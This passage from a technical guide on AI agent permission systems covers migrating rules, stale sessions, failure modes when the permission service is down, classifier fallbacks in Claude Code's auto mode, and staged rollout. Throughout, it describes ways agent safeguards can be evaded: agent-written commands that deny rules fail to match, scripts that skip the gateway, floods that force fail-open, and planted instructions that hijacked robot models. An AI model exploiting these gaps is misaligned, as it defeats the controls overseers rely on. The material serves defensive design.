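If the new system alone is right, the company can switch to it and keep a list, *E*, of the few old permissions that people still need. Agents may then make the calls in *N* ∪ *E*. Somebody has to ask for each entry in *E*, whereas running both systems (*N* ∪ *O*) keeps everything in *O* unless somebody objects.

Suppose 12 of the 200 agents handle warranty claims under a contract that promises refunds of up to $500 until the end of the month. The entry could look like this:

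| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Who | the 12 warranty agents |
| What | refunds of up to $500 on warranty orders |
| Withheld meanwhile | changing the card a refund goes to |
| Reason | existing contract |
| Owner | head of warranty |
| Ends | 31 January, 18:00 |

The third row is easy to forget, but without it the 12 agents would have both the old limit and the new card feature, and the impostor's trick would work on them.

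At most 7.2 newly forbidden refunds an hour could go through under this exception, compared with 120 while all 200 agents keep the old limit. Over a two-week migration with agents working around the clock, that is about 2,400 refunds instead of 40,320, which would have a total face value between $4 million and $20 million. The worst case for stale tokens is 134 refunds, so long migrations matter more than slow caches.

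The permission service should end the exception on its end date unless the owner deliberately renews it. If an exception is on its fourth renewal, the company probably never really wanted to change the rule behind it.

An end date tied to a software release is weaker, because a machine that nobody updates never reaches the release in which the exception ends. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a flag called `--full-auto`, which combined several permission settings into one switch. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The --full-auto Deprecation* (2026), the flag kept working for one release cycle, with a warning, before it was removed. That gave teams time to change their scripts.

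### The order of adding and removing blocks

Some calls, such as deleting a customer's account, should stay forbidden throughout the migration. If the company removes the old block at 12:00 and the new one takes effect at 12:20, agents could make these calls for 20 minutes even though both systems prohibit them. This is worse than the union, where agents get every permission that either system allows.

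Suppose instead that the new block starts at 11:40 and the old one stays until 12:00. Every call must pass both, so for 20 minutes agents can do only what both allow. With 120 refunds over $100 an hour, about 40 would be refused a little earlier than planned, and agents couldn't change cards until noon. Staff can sort these cases out afterwards, whereas a deleted account may be impossible to restore.

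The new block has to be enforced before the old one is removed. A rule in observe mode isn't enough, because it doesn't stop calls. While both blocks are active, a refused test call doesn't prove that the new one works, since the old one would refuse the call anyway. The log therefore needs to record which system refused it. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, includes a test of this kind. The tester added a deny rule during a live session and then issued a matching call. AgentWall refused the call without a restart, and its log recorded the reloaded policy as the source of the refusal.

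Sometimes the supplier sets the date of the move. Google Cloud customers could once use a company-wide policy setting to control the use of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. Google Cloud deprecated that setting on 17 February 2026 and shut it down on 17 March, according to its *Organization policy control of MCP servers deprecation*. Deny policies in its general access system were the replacement, and customers had 28 days to put them in place while the old block still worked. If a customer missed the date, access would have depended on which agents already held permission to call MCP tools, which an administrator relying on the old block may never have checked.

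A migration that both tightens and loosens permissions can be split into two steps. The company first applies the $100 limit everywhere, moving from *O* to *O* ∩ *N*, and then switches on the card feature, moving to *N*. At each stage, everything an agent can do is allowed under a single system, either the old or the new. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for companies that run agents, has an approval procedure that fits this split. Two people must sign a loosening before it takes effect, but one person can order a tightening at once and notify the others afterwards. The model justifies this on the grounds that a refusal creates no new security risk. That seems right for security but incomplete for the business, since an agent stopped halfway through a refund can leave the order marked as refunded with no money sent. The model does track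 how tightenings affect availability.

In this model, each policy has a numbered epoch, and services reject anything issued under an epoch below a minimum. If a new policy turns out to be faulty, an administrator republishes the old rules under a new, higher epoch number and revokes the tokens issued under the faulty epoch. Lowering the minimum to restore the old epoch would also revive every permission revoked since then.

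### Routes and names that the new rules miss

This assumes that every call reaches the new system. An old script may still hold a key to the payment system and send refunds there directly. If one refund in ten is sent this way, 12 newly forbidden refunds an hour will get through, even after the migration has officially ended. Replacing the payment system's key and giving the new one only to the gateway would prevent this. Scripts that had bypassed the gateway would then fail, and their owners' complaints would help identify them quickly.

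Several enforcement points can also apply different rules. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of three teams that separately maintain a model gateway, a check inside the agent framework and a check in front of MCP tools. A changed threshold reaches only two of these enforcement points. The paper proposes generating all three configurations from one source file. This prevents them from being written differently, but someone still has to deploy all three.

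A route can also be only partly covered. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the classifier reviews a piece of code once, before it runs, and doesn't review the tool calls inside it. Deny rules still apply to those calls, but Anthropic warns that Claude can write shell commands in forms the rules don't match.

The new system also needs a default for tools that its rules don't list. Suppose the rules list 40 tools and the agents have 41. If the default is to deny, the forty-first tool stops working and somebody notices. If the default is to allow, *N* contains every call to an unlisted tool, including tools that don't exist yet.

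Products differ in what they allow by default, sometimes within one product. On Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, built-in tools run without approval unless the developer chooses otherwise, but tools from MCP servers require approval by default. Anthropic explains that this keeps a tool newly added to a server from running without approval. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once an administrator has listed the permitted permission profiles in Codex, it denies all others, including profiles that future versions may introduce.

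A program that ignores settings it doesn't recognise will also ignore misspelled or outdated ones, so a restriction can vanish in an upgrade without any message. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that Codex version 0.149.0 retired an old approval policy and began to fail on unknown configuration keys. Vaughan expected the changes around that release to break some teams' automated jobs.

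### Consistent updates in computer networks

Network engineers have studied a closely related problem. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with one entry switch and three filters. The network must block remote logins from guests and unknown users but allow them from students and staff. At first, guest traffic goes through filter 1, which blocks remote logins, and student traffic goes through filter 2, which lets everything pass. The operator wants to move guest traffic to filter 2 and student traffic to filter 3.

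The old and new arrangements are both correct. But if the operator updates the entry switch first, guests reach filter 2 while it still lets everything pass. If the operator updates filter 2 first, it blocks students. Some changes have no safe order. For this one, the safe order is to move the students, wait for their last packets to clear filter 2, turn on the filter's block and then move the guests.

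Reitblatt and colleagues' general solution gives each packet a version number. The operator installs the new rules inside the network alongside the old ones, and the new rules apply only to packets marked "version 2". Once all the new rules are in place, the entry switches start marking arriving packets "version 2". Each packet is therefore processed under only the old rules or only the new ones. Changing every switch at the same instant would not achieve this, because packets already inside the network would be processed under a mixture of old and new rules.

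They proved that if a property of a single packet's path holds under both the old and the new rules, it also holds throughout such an update, so the operator needs to check only the two end states. Switches must hold both sets of rules for a while, which roughly doubled the number of rules in most of their tests. Sukapuram and Barua (2023) point out in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the method also doesn't specify when the last old packet has gone and the old rules can be deleted.

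The refund company could mark each agent session with a version in the same way. The old rules forbid redirecting refunds, and the new rules forbid refunds of more than $100. A session that follows only one version therefore can't redirect a refund of more than $100, which the impostor's trick requires.

The guarantee has two gaps. First, Reitblatt and colleagues exclude properties that relate several packets, so an impostor with two chat windows could change the card in a new session and collect $450 in an old one. Second, and more seriously, the theorem protects only properties that were already true before the update. "No refund exceeds $100" is false under the old rules, so even a consistent update can't make it true for sessions that still follow them.

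### How long a session should keep its version

A packet crosses a network in a fraction of a second, so letting it finish under the old rules has almost no downside. For longer exchanges, Reitblatt and colleagues define a stronger guarantee that all packets in a connection follow the same version of the rules. They intend it for cases such as a web server that must receive all of a connection's packets, but they warn that if rules are too broad, new connections can keep the old version in use indefinitely.

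Agent sessions can last for hours. If the 200 agents run eight-hour sessions with evenly spread start times, and each session keeps the version it started with, the number of sessions using the old limit falls steadily to zero over eight hours. The company should expect 120 × 8 / 2 = 480 refunds that the new limit forbids. If all the sessions had started just before the change, there would be 960.

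On Anthropic's hosted platform, for example, running sessions keep the tool settings they started with, and updates apply only to later sessions. A developer who needs a restriction to apply immediately has to end the running sessions or enforce the restriction somewhere else.

Under the 2025 version of MCP, a session ID can lead back to an earlier connection, so a gateway has to check where the ID points before it applies the current authorisation settings, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The July 2026 version has no reusable protocol session, and each request carries the client's identity. This removes one place where an old state can survive, but the agent's own session continues as before.

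A weaker guarantee from network research suits agents better. In *Reverse Update*, Mattos, Duarte and Pujolle require only that each later step handle a packet under the same policy as the step before or a more recent one. For agents, this means a session may move to the new rules but never back to the old ones. It could issue a $450 refund at 11:59 and have the next one refused at 12:01.

The company can go further by applying the new prohibition to every session immediately and the new card feature only to sessions that start after the change. Running sessions then have only the permissions that the old and new systems share (*O* ∩ *N*), and new sessions have *N*. The new system allows every call that either group can make, so the impostor no longer gains anything by using two chat windows. A new session could still redirect a $450 refund that was already queued, unless the payment system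 checks again before paying.

Moving a session forward can leave its agent with a plan made for the old rules. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a policy changes during a task, with 240 runs for each method, in half of which the current policy allowed the action:

| Method | Forbidden actions carried out (of 240 runs) | Permitted actions completed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a stored copy of the policy | 120 | 0 |
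| Read the current policy, then propose the action | 1 | 120 |
| The same, with an added version check | 0 | 83 |

Reading the current policy prevented all but one of the mistakes. The added check stopped the last one but also blocked 37 permitted actions. The check may be worthwhile for large refunds, but it is hard to justify for order lookups.

In a separate test, agents whose outdated proposals were blocked received an explanation of the mismatch and one chance to correct the proposal. None of the 120 permitted actions went through. When the agents instead wrote a new proposal from the updated policy, all 120 did. This suggests that when a session changes version, the agent should read the new rules and plan the step again rather than correct the old proposal. More than one attempt at correction might have helped, though.

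*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes two common extremes: granting access for a whole session without reconsidering it, and requiring confirmation after every step. Reconsidering access when the policy version changes is a natural middle ground, since such changes are rare and the permission service can detect exactly when they happen.

### When the same configuration means different things

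Even a company that never edits its permission settings can go through a migration, because the defaults change when the software does. The mode in which Claude Code starts is an example. With no mode set, a new terminal session on a Mac starts as follows, provided auto mode is available to it:

| Installed version | Plan | Starting mode |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.220 | Team | Manual |
| 2.1.250 | Team | auto |
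| 2.1.250 | Enterprise | Manual |
| 2.1.290 | Enterprise | auto |

According to Anthropic, auto mode became the built-in default for some plans in version 2.1.228 and for every plan in 2.1.283. Developers with identical settings files can therefore have different default modes, depending on their version and plan. Auto mode isn't always more permissive, since its classifier blocks some actions that a tired user might approve. But an administrator who assumes that a person sees each risky command would be wrong about the laptops running in auto mode.

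Since version 2.1.302, automated runs with no person present start in Manual mode by default, and calls that need approval fail unless a rule or program approves them. Before that, a run with no mode set could start in auto mode if it didn't download Anthropic's feature settings. Turning off usage reporting could prevent that download, so a privacy setting could change what an agent was allowed to do.

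The version also determines how soon a restriction takes effect. An administrator can forbid auto mode for the whole organisation. From version 2.1.251 on, a running session leaves auto mode when that setting reaches it. On earlier versions, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended. The ban would therefore apply only to new sessions on the two laptops with version 2.1.250, while on the one with 2.1.290 it would also apply immediately to running sessions.

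Security fixes likewise split a fleet into updated and outdated machines. The personal agent OpenClaw rechecks queued actions after an operator tightens the policy from version 2026.3.22 on, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30547 · Npm · Openclaw*. Older versions still run those actions without rechecking them.

Upgrading every system to the same version doesn't always tighten permissions everywhere. To reduce the risk from a known vulnerability, Kubernetes 1.22 removed permission to edit certain network records from two standard roles, but only in clusters created with that version or later. Older clusters that upgraded kept the wider roles, in effect a compatibility exception with no owner or end date. Two clusters running identical software can therefore have different permissions depending on when they were created.

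To get uniform behaviour, a company has to set the mode explicitly and require a minimum version. In Claude Code, setting the starting mode doesn't rule out auto mode, because users can switch modes with a keystroke. The organisation-wide ban removes that option. The company should also check which mode each machine's sessions are actually in, since the settings file alone doesn't determine it.

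## When the permission service stops answering

Even if a company's policies and tokens are up to date, its agents depend on the permission service to answer. If the service doesn't respond, the enforcement point can let the call run (fail open), block it (fail closed), or apply the last policy it received (the *last-known policy*).

Suppose the refund company's permission service is down for 20 minutes, during which the 200 agents propose 2,000 calls, and 40 of those calls are refunds that the new $100 limit forbids. If the system fails open, all 40 go through, along with any proposed refund above $500. If it fails closed, it blocks the 40 but also the other 1,960 calls, which nobody objects to. Checking calls against a copy of the current policy would block only the 40. A copy from before the change would allow the 40 but still block a $2,000 refund.

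### Timeouts, crashes, empty policies and missing counters

The enforcement point's failure setting doesn't cover every kind of failure. The table shows what happens to a $450 refund after the company has lowered the limit to $100:

| What fails | Fail open | Fail closed | Last-known policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer comes too late | The refund runs | The refund fails | The limit in the copy applies |
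| The service has crashed | The refund runs | The refund fails | The limit in the copy applies |
| The service restarts with no rules | The policy engine's default applies | The policy engine's default applies | The old limit applies, if the service kept it |
| The store of counters is missing | The refund fails, but caps on the number of refunds stop working | The refund fails | The limit in the copy applies, with old counts or none |

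After a timeout, the enforcement point can't determine whether the service missed the request or has already decided it. The log may later show an "allow" for a refund that never ran because the enforcement point failed closed, or a "deny" for one that ran because it failed open. The client library of Oathpost, the permission system that Shaw tested, doesn't retry after such a timeout because the service may already have recorded a decision.

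A frozen component is harder to detect than a crashed one and causes more trouble. After a crash, the connection fails at once and the enforcement point can try another server. When Shaw froze Oathpost's database, the database's own time limits stopped working because the frozen server was supposed to enforce them, so requests in progress waited. Oathpost still refused new requests promptly, but only because it accepts at most 64 at a time.

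An empty policy is harder to detect because the service still answers. The enforcement point receives what looks like a normal decision, so its failure setting never applies, and the service itself has to check for missing rules. Amazon's policy engine would deny every call because no rule permits any. An engine that allows any call that no rule forbids would approve both the $450 refund and the deletion of a customer's account.

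Oathpost's policy engine restarts with no policy loaded, but in Shaw's tests correct decisions resumed within about a second. Shaw attributes the quick recovery to Oathpost's version check on every request, which reinstalls the current policy, but inferred this from the code and didn't measure it. Kubernetes could have a similar gap when it starts. *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design proposal, notes that the rules for checking changes to a cluster may not load correctly if the cluster's database is unavailable or corrupted. It proposes loading critical rules from files before the server accepts its first request.

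A missing counter store disables only some of the rules. Suppose the company also caps each agent at ten refunds a day. Without the counts, the service can still check a $450 refund against the $100 limit, but it can't check whether a $90 refund is an agent's second or eleventh. An agent could then split the $450 into five refunds of $90, even if it had already reached its cap. Oathpost refuses the call only if the agent's role both enforces its rules and fails closed. For every other role, it counts from zero and marks the affected rules as "not evaluated". So a role that enforces its rules but keeps Oathpost's default of failing open would lose its caps but not its $100 limit.

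### What Kubernetes and Envoy do by default

Kubernetes and Envoy both block requests by default when a permission check fails, but an administrator can reverse that with one setting. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes an *admission webhook* as an HTTP callback that receives requests to change the cluster and can check or alter them. Each webhook has a `failurePolicy`, which applies if the webhook returns an error or exceeds its time limit (10 seconds by default). Under `Fail`, the default, Kubernetes rejects the request. Under `Ignore`, it continues without the check.

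Add-on software can install webhooks that don't use the Kubernetes default of `Fail`. KEDA, which adjusts how many copies of a program run on a cluster, registers its webhooks with `Ignore`, so a change goes through unchecked when KEDA's controller is unavailable. Administrators who always want the check have to choose `Fail` themselves, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* for version 2.13. An administrator who knows only the Kubernetes default could assume that every webhook on the cluster blocks changes when it is unavailable.

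Envoy, a network proxy, can check each request with an external authorisation service before forwarding it. If it can't reach the service, or the service returns a server error, Envoy rejects the request unless `failure_mode_allow` is on. With that setting on, Envoy can add a header to each request it lets through unchecked. The refund company's payment system could use this header to reject unchecked refunds over $100 while accepting smaller ones.

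Envoy waits 200 milliseconds for an answer by default, so its failure setting can matter even when nothing is broken. In Shaw's runs without faults, the slowest 1% of answers typically took 245 milliseconds or longer. At Envoy's default limit, more than 60 of the refund company's 6,000 calls an hour would count as failures. A longer limit would avoid most of these failures, but agents would wait longer in an outage.

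*Faramesh* reports that its control layer denied or deferred the action in all 200 test cases involving a timeout or an emergency stop. The tests, which the developer ran on one workstation, show that the system blocks actions as designed but don't measure how much useful work it blocks.

### Shaw's fault tests

Shaw's study is more informative because it covers both settings and records what happened to each call. Besides its fail mode, every role in Oathpost has a mode that determines what happens to a "deny":

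| Mode and fail mode | The service answers "deny" | The service doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce, closed | The call fails | The call fails |
| Enforce, open | The call fails | The call runs and leaves a gap marker |
| Observe, closed | The call runs | The call fails |
| Observe, open | The call runs | The call runs and leaves a gap marker |

A *gap marker* is the local record of a call that ran without a decision. The client library later sends it to a central collector. Oathpost's documentation recommends the first row for roles that enforce their rules, but Oathpost puts those roles in the second row by default.

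In the main experiment, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including killing, freezing and slowing the database, cutting its network connection, filling its storage, and killing the permission service, its policy engine and its counter store. Shaw ran each fault five times and did five more runs without a fault, for a total of 70. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, and most faults lasted 20 seconds. Of the 155,946 requests, 125,112 got a decision, 29,166 were refused because the service couldn't make or record a decision, and 1,668 got no answer.

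A separate checker then compared the decisions each client had received with the log and found that each appeared there exactly once. To confirm that the checker could detect a loss, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it permanently, then crashed it. Seven decisions that clients had received disappeared from the log. The log still passed its tamper check in all five of these runs because the missing entries were the newest and the rest of the chain was intact. A company that relies on its log to find out what happened in an outage should therefore check that the database saves entries before confirming them.

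Besides the late decisions, the log contained 287 that never reached the client. None of the affected calls would have run under a role that fails closed.

Shaw then ran 17,810 calls through the real client library, 6,000 of them without any fault. Half the agents had a role that enforced its rules and failed closed, while the other half had a role that only observed and failed open.

| Component killed | Closed role: calls blocked | Open role: calls that left a gap marker |
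|---|---|---|
| Database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Permission service | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
| Counter store | 105 of 2,123 | 65 of 1,989 |

Every call that ran under the closed role had a recorded "allow". Every call that ran under the open role left a decision, a gap marker, or both, and 103 left only a marker. The 65 calls in the last row left both. Without its counter store, the service took longer than the client's two-second limit, so the client let the call run and wrote a marker, and the service recorded its decision afterwards. Adding decisions and gap markers together would count these calls twice. Shaw suggests including the client's deadline in each request, so that the service doesn't decide calls after the client has stopped waiting, but hasn't tested this.

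The permission service records every decision before answering, and at low load, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. The service can write only one entry at a time to a customer's log, and each entry blocks the next for about 13 milliseconds. Across five repetitions, the highest rate at which 99% of answers for one customer arrived within half a second ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second, with a median of 58.5.

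That is more than enough for the refund company, but a slow database could still cause an outage. Shaw estimates that an extra 100 milliseconds on each exchange with the database would limit a customer to about 2.5 decisions a second. When 30 requests a second arrived under these conditions, clients received only 1.09 decisions a second. A company that puts its permission service and its database in data centres far from each other could get close to this limit without any component failing.

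These results come from one laptop and one early version of a product that Shaw built. Shaw caused one fault at a time and tested only three of the 13 faults through the client library. For a company tightening its rules, the main gap is that the tests never checked whether a forbidden call, such as the $450 refund, stays blocked during a fault, because the enforcing role made only permitted calls. Shaw also did not crash the client to see whether gap markers survive.

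### When failing open is cheaper

Suppose the permission service would have denied a share *p* of the calls made during an outage. Running a call that should have been denied costs *H*, and blocking one that should have run costs *C*. For *n* calls, failing open costs *n* × *p* × *H* and failing closed costs *n* × (1 − *p*) × *C*. Failing open is therefore cheaper only when

**H / C < (1 − p) / p**

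At *p* = 2%, the right-hand side is 49, and at *p* = 20% it is 4. If blocking a legitimate call costs the refund company $5 in staff time and goodwill, failing open at 2% is worthwhile as long as a wrongly executed call costs less than $245. At 20%, that limit falls to $20.

But one average for all calls is misleading. The company's 2% consists entirely of refunds between $100 and $500, and the enforcement point can read the amount from the call itself. For order lookups, *p* is close to zero, so failing open is nearly always cheaper. If the rule has no exceptions, *p* is 100% for refunds over $100, and failing open is never cheaper. Even if supervisors would have approved half of these refunds, the threshold would be 1, and paying a $450 refund by mistake almost always costs more than delaying a legitimate one.

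The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same during an outage. If customers discover that large refunds are going through, more of them will ask for them. The share would rise from 2% to 20% if forbidden calls rose from 120 to 1,470 an hour, only about seven more per agent.

Someone might also cause the outage deliberately. Once 64 requests are in progress, an Oathpost worker rejects the next one with the same error code it uses when it cannot decide. An attacker could therefore flood the service with harmless requests so that calls from a role that fails open run unchecked. To prevent this, the company could limit how many requests each agent can make, or have the enforcement point block a call when the error indicates overload. The second option would stop more legitimate work on busy days.

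Some harm can't be undone, and an average doesn't show this. The formula treats a thousand losses of $10 like one loss of $10,000, but a small company might survive the $10 losses more easily because it would notice the problem partway through. An agent that deletes a customer's account may destroy records that money can't restore. For such calls, it makes more sense to consider the worst case and whether the company could bear it.

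Failing closed does more harm the longer an outage lasts. If a refund waits ten minutes in a queue, the customer may not notice. After six hours, customers will be calling the company's human staff, who can't do the work of 200 agents.

### Outages that argue for failing open

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 shows how disruptive failing closed can be. A component called Service Control checks requests to Google's APIs, including whether the customer is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, its engineers had added a quota check in May without proper error handling. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and spread to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed each time it read the policy, and customers' requests failed.

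Google finished switching off the faulty check after about 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because its restarting servers all tried to read the same database at once and overloaded it. Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so it could still serve requests when one check failed. It also promised to spread such data more gradually and make servers wait a random time before retrying. The refund company would need random waits too, since 200 blocked agents could overload a permission service that had just restarted.

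Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had two comparable outages later that year. On 18 November, a file used to recognise bots grew past a size limit and the software that reads it failed, so many websites returned errors. On Cloudflare's older proxy software, requests still went through, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots turned away real people. As with the empty policy, other software treated a meaningless value as valid. On 5 December, a change to Cloudflare's firewall triggered a programming error that affected about 28% of its web traffic for around 25 minutes.

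In its post-mortem of the December outage, Cloudflare promised to replace this kind of failure in its critical components. If a configuration file was corrupt, the software would log the error and either return to a known good version or pass traffic without a score. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

In these cases, *H* was small and *C* was very large. Letting a customer exceed a quota for an hour, or letting some bots reach a website, usually does limited damage, while blocking requests can take a whole business offline. The same reasoning supports allowing order lookups during an outage, but not refunds over $100.

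Returning to a known good version is a sensible compromise for most failures, but it can undo a tightening. If the file with the $100 limit is corrupt, the last good version still has the $500 limit. The company could avoid this by keeping its newest prohibitions in a short, simple list that the enforcement point applies whichever version is in use.

### Rules for each kind of call

The refund company doesn't have to choose one setting for all calls. It could give its enforcement point a short list like this one:

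| Call | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|
| Look up an order of the customer in the conversation | It runs and leaves a gap marker |
| Refund up to $100 | Up to three per agent run under the last-known policy |
| Refund over $100 | It waits for a fresh check |
| Change the card a refund goes to | It waits for a fresh check |
| Delete a customer's account | It fails |
| Freeze an account that the customer reports as stolen | It runs as an emergency action |

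The refund cap in the second row limits the worst case to 200 × 3 × $100 = $60,000. The enforcement point has to count these refunds itself, because the central counters may be unavailable too. The first row covers only the current customer's orders, since an agent that can read any order could leak other people's addresses.

The last row, emergency actions, needs the most care. The company approves these actions in advance because blocking them could cause serious harm. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a small set of them for robots controlled by language models. Normally, the system compares each action with a mission that a human operator has signed, and rejects the action if a field is missing, information is out of date or the check itself fails. A separate policy would allow a few actions regardless, each only under narrow conditions, such as stopping, releasing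 dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. A crash of the checking component must never let the model's commands reach the motors directly.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the normal check but not the emergency set. Two models followed a planted instruction in 109 of 240 attack trials, and the check rejected all 109 resulting actions. One early trial suggests how an emergency action could go wrong. The robot was supposed to return to its base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written that condition into the mission, so the check approved an unwarranted return. It rejected the same action once the mission included the condition.

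Attackers can also fake emergencies. The attacks that Chepuri and Srivastava describe include false alarms meant to make a robot stop, wait or go back to base. At the refund company, someone could repeatedly ask an agent to freeze another person's account. An emergency action should therefore do little damage when it isn't needed, and the enforcement point should be able to check the action's conditions without the permission service. For example, the enforcement point could allow a freeze only on the account the customer has logged into, and only once a day. Staff could reverse a mistaken freeze in minutes.

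### Falling back to human approval

Another option is to ask a person whenever the permission service can't answer. At 30 seconds per call, the refund company's 6,000 calls an hour would take 50 reviewers. If reviewers saw only the 120 refunds over $100 and spent a minute on each, two would be enough.

Reviewers also have to notice what they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

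Human reviewers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An outage that sends people hundreds of prompts would therefore make them less careful while the company depends on their review.

Anthropic sells the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user would. The study also didn't measure how people who review refunds for a living would perform. But if they did only as well as these testers, about 104 of the 120 forbidden refunds an hour would still go through, and human approval would be much closer to failing open than to failing closed.

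Data from real sessions give this some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and users may have chosen different modes for different work.

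People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because they don't like it, so this doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans. Still, the refund company would probably get better decisions by showing a supervisor a short list of pending refunds, with the reason for each, than by interrupting them 120 times an hour.

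### How Claude Code handles a missing verdict

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these options. Its classifier acts as the permission service for actions that no fixed rule settles. According to Anthropic, if the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and they return no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn. If the server doesn't offer this kind of review for the session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier model as a backup.

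Anthropic's *Error reference* explains that reading files, searching and editing files in the working directory don't need the classifier's approval, so an agent can still do useful work while it is overloaded. Deny rules also keep working, because Claude Code applies them before it consults the classifier, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. This resembles the refund company's list, under which low-risk calls run, calls under a fixed prohibition stay blocked and all others wait.

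A conversation can also become too long for the classifier to read. In an interactive session, Claude Code then asks the user to approve the action. In an automated run, it stops, because the conversation will only get longer, so retrying can't succeed.

The classifier's review of a sub-agent's finished work is one check that does fail open. The review normally happens before the main agent reads the sub-agent's report. If the classifier is unavailable, Anthropic says, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note telling the main agent to verify the work. The classifier has normally reviewed the sub-agent's individual actions already, which reduces the risk, but a false or manipulated report could still mislead the main agent.

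Claude Code treats repeated denials differently from missing verdicts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these limits as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. The post says automated runs end when they reach a limit because nobody is there to ask, but Anthropic's newer documentation says the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

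In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, 20 wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls, and independent errors would almost never reach the shorter limit of three in a row. Errors often aren't independent, though. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, and in that case asking the user makes sense. But if the agent is trying something dangerous, the decision moves from a classifier that caught 89% of dangerous commands to a person who may catch far fewer.

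The classifier's design also suggests a fallback between blocking everything and asking a person. Anthropic explains that a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged. The second stage reduces the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 actions from real sessions. If the slower stage were unavailable, a company could rely on the first alone. This would block about one harmless call in twelve, compared with all of them under a strict fail-closed setting, and would probably miss fewer dangerous ones than usual.

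## Introducing stricter rules in stages

A company can't choose when its permission service fails, but it can choose how to introduce a stricter rule. Introducing it in stages lets the company find mistakes before they affect every agent. In exchange, some agents keep the old permission for longer. For the refund limit, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the company measures | What permits the next stage |
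|---|---|---|
| Replay of past calls | Past refunds that the new limit would have blocked | Somebody has explained each kind of blocked refund |
| Observe mode | Live refunds that the new limit would have blocked | A large enough sample contains no wrongly blocked refund |
| Enforcement for 20 agents | Finished conversations, repeated attempts, split refunds | The 20 agents finish about as much work as the other 180 |
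| Enforcement for 100 agents, then all 200 | The same, and the supervisors' workload | Supervisors keep up with requests for approval |
| Draining | Old sessions still open | None are left |
| Removal of exceptions | Refunds that still rely on an exception | Every exception has ended |
| Review | Refunds above $100 that went out, and anything agents left behind | Staff have dealt with each item |

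### Replaying past calls

Replay checks logged calls against the new rule without running them. Uber built a tool for this after an accidental policy change on an important gateway left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. About 10% of the policy changes Uber employees make by hand remove a permission, and any of those could cause an outage.

Uber's tool runs each past access through two copies of the permission engine, one with the current policies and one with the proposed change, and reports where the results differ. It doesn't compare the new result with the logged one, because the log reflects the policy at the time. If the refund company had lowered its limit from $1,000 to $500 a month ago, a comparison with the log would list an $800 refund from two months ago as newly blocked, although the current rule already blocks it.

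The report takes about 30 seconds to run. A reviewer can rerun it before approving the change, since other changes may have made it out of date. The reviewer can also test several pending changes together.

The log must contain whatever the rule depends on. To save space, Uber keeps only the distinct combinations of who did what to which resource, without counts. That is enough to decide whether one service may call another. But a refund limit also depends on the amount, and the refund company needs the counts to estimate its exposure. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a similar tool that doesn't support conditions attached to a permission and returns "unknown" for them. A $100 refund limit is such a condition. The simulation also fails on more than 5,000 log entries, and the refund company's 200 agents would produce that many in 50 minutes.

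Replay can't cover work that didn't happen during the logged period. Google's simulator goes back 90 days and Uber's goes back 30 for its more detailed rules, so a yearly job could easily be missing. Google's simulator also doesn't follow permissions that one account passes to another in a narrower token. If an administrator removes a role from the first account, the second loses access too, but the simulator doesn't report that loss. The same problem could occur when a main agent hands tokens to sub-agents.

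A month of the refund company's logs would contain about 86,400 refunds between $100 and $500. Staff can group them by reason, such as warranty claims or damaged goods, and decide for each group whether to block it, require approval or write an exception. They can start with the largest groups, because the old limit stays in force while they work.

### What replay misses

Replay, as *Faramesh* defines it, deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning. The permission service evaluates the same action under a different policy, without rerunning the model. This shows exactly what the new policy would decide for each recorded action, but after the first blocked call, the rest of the log describes a conversation that wouldn't have happened under that policy.

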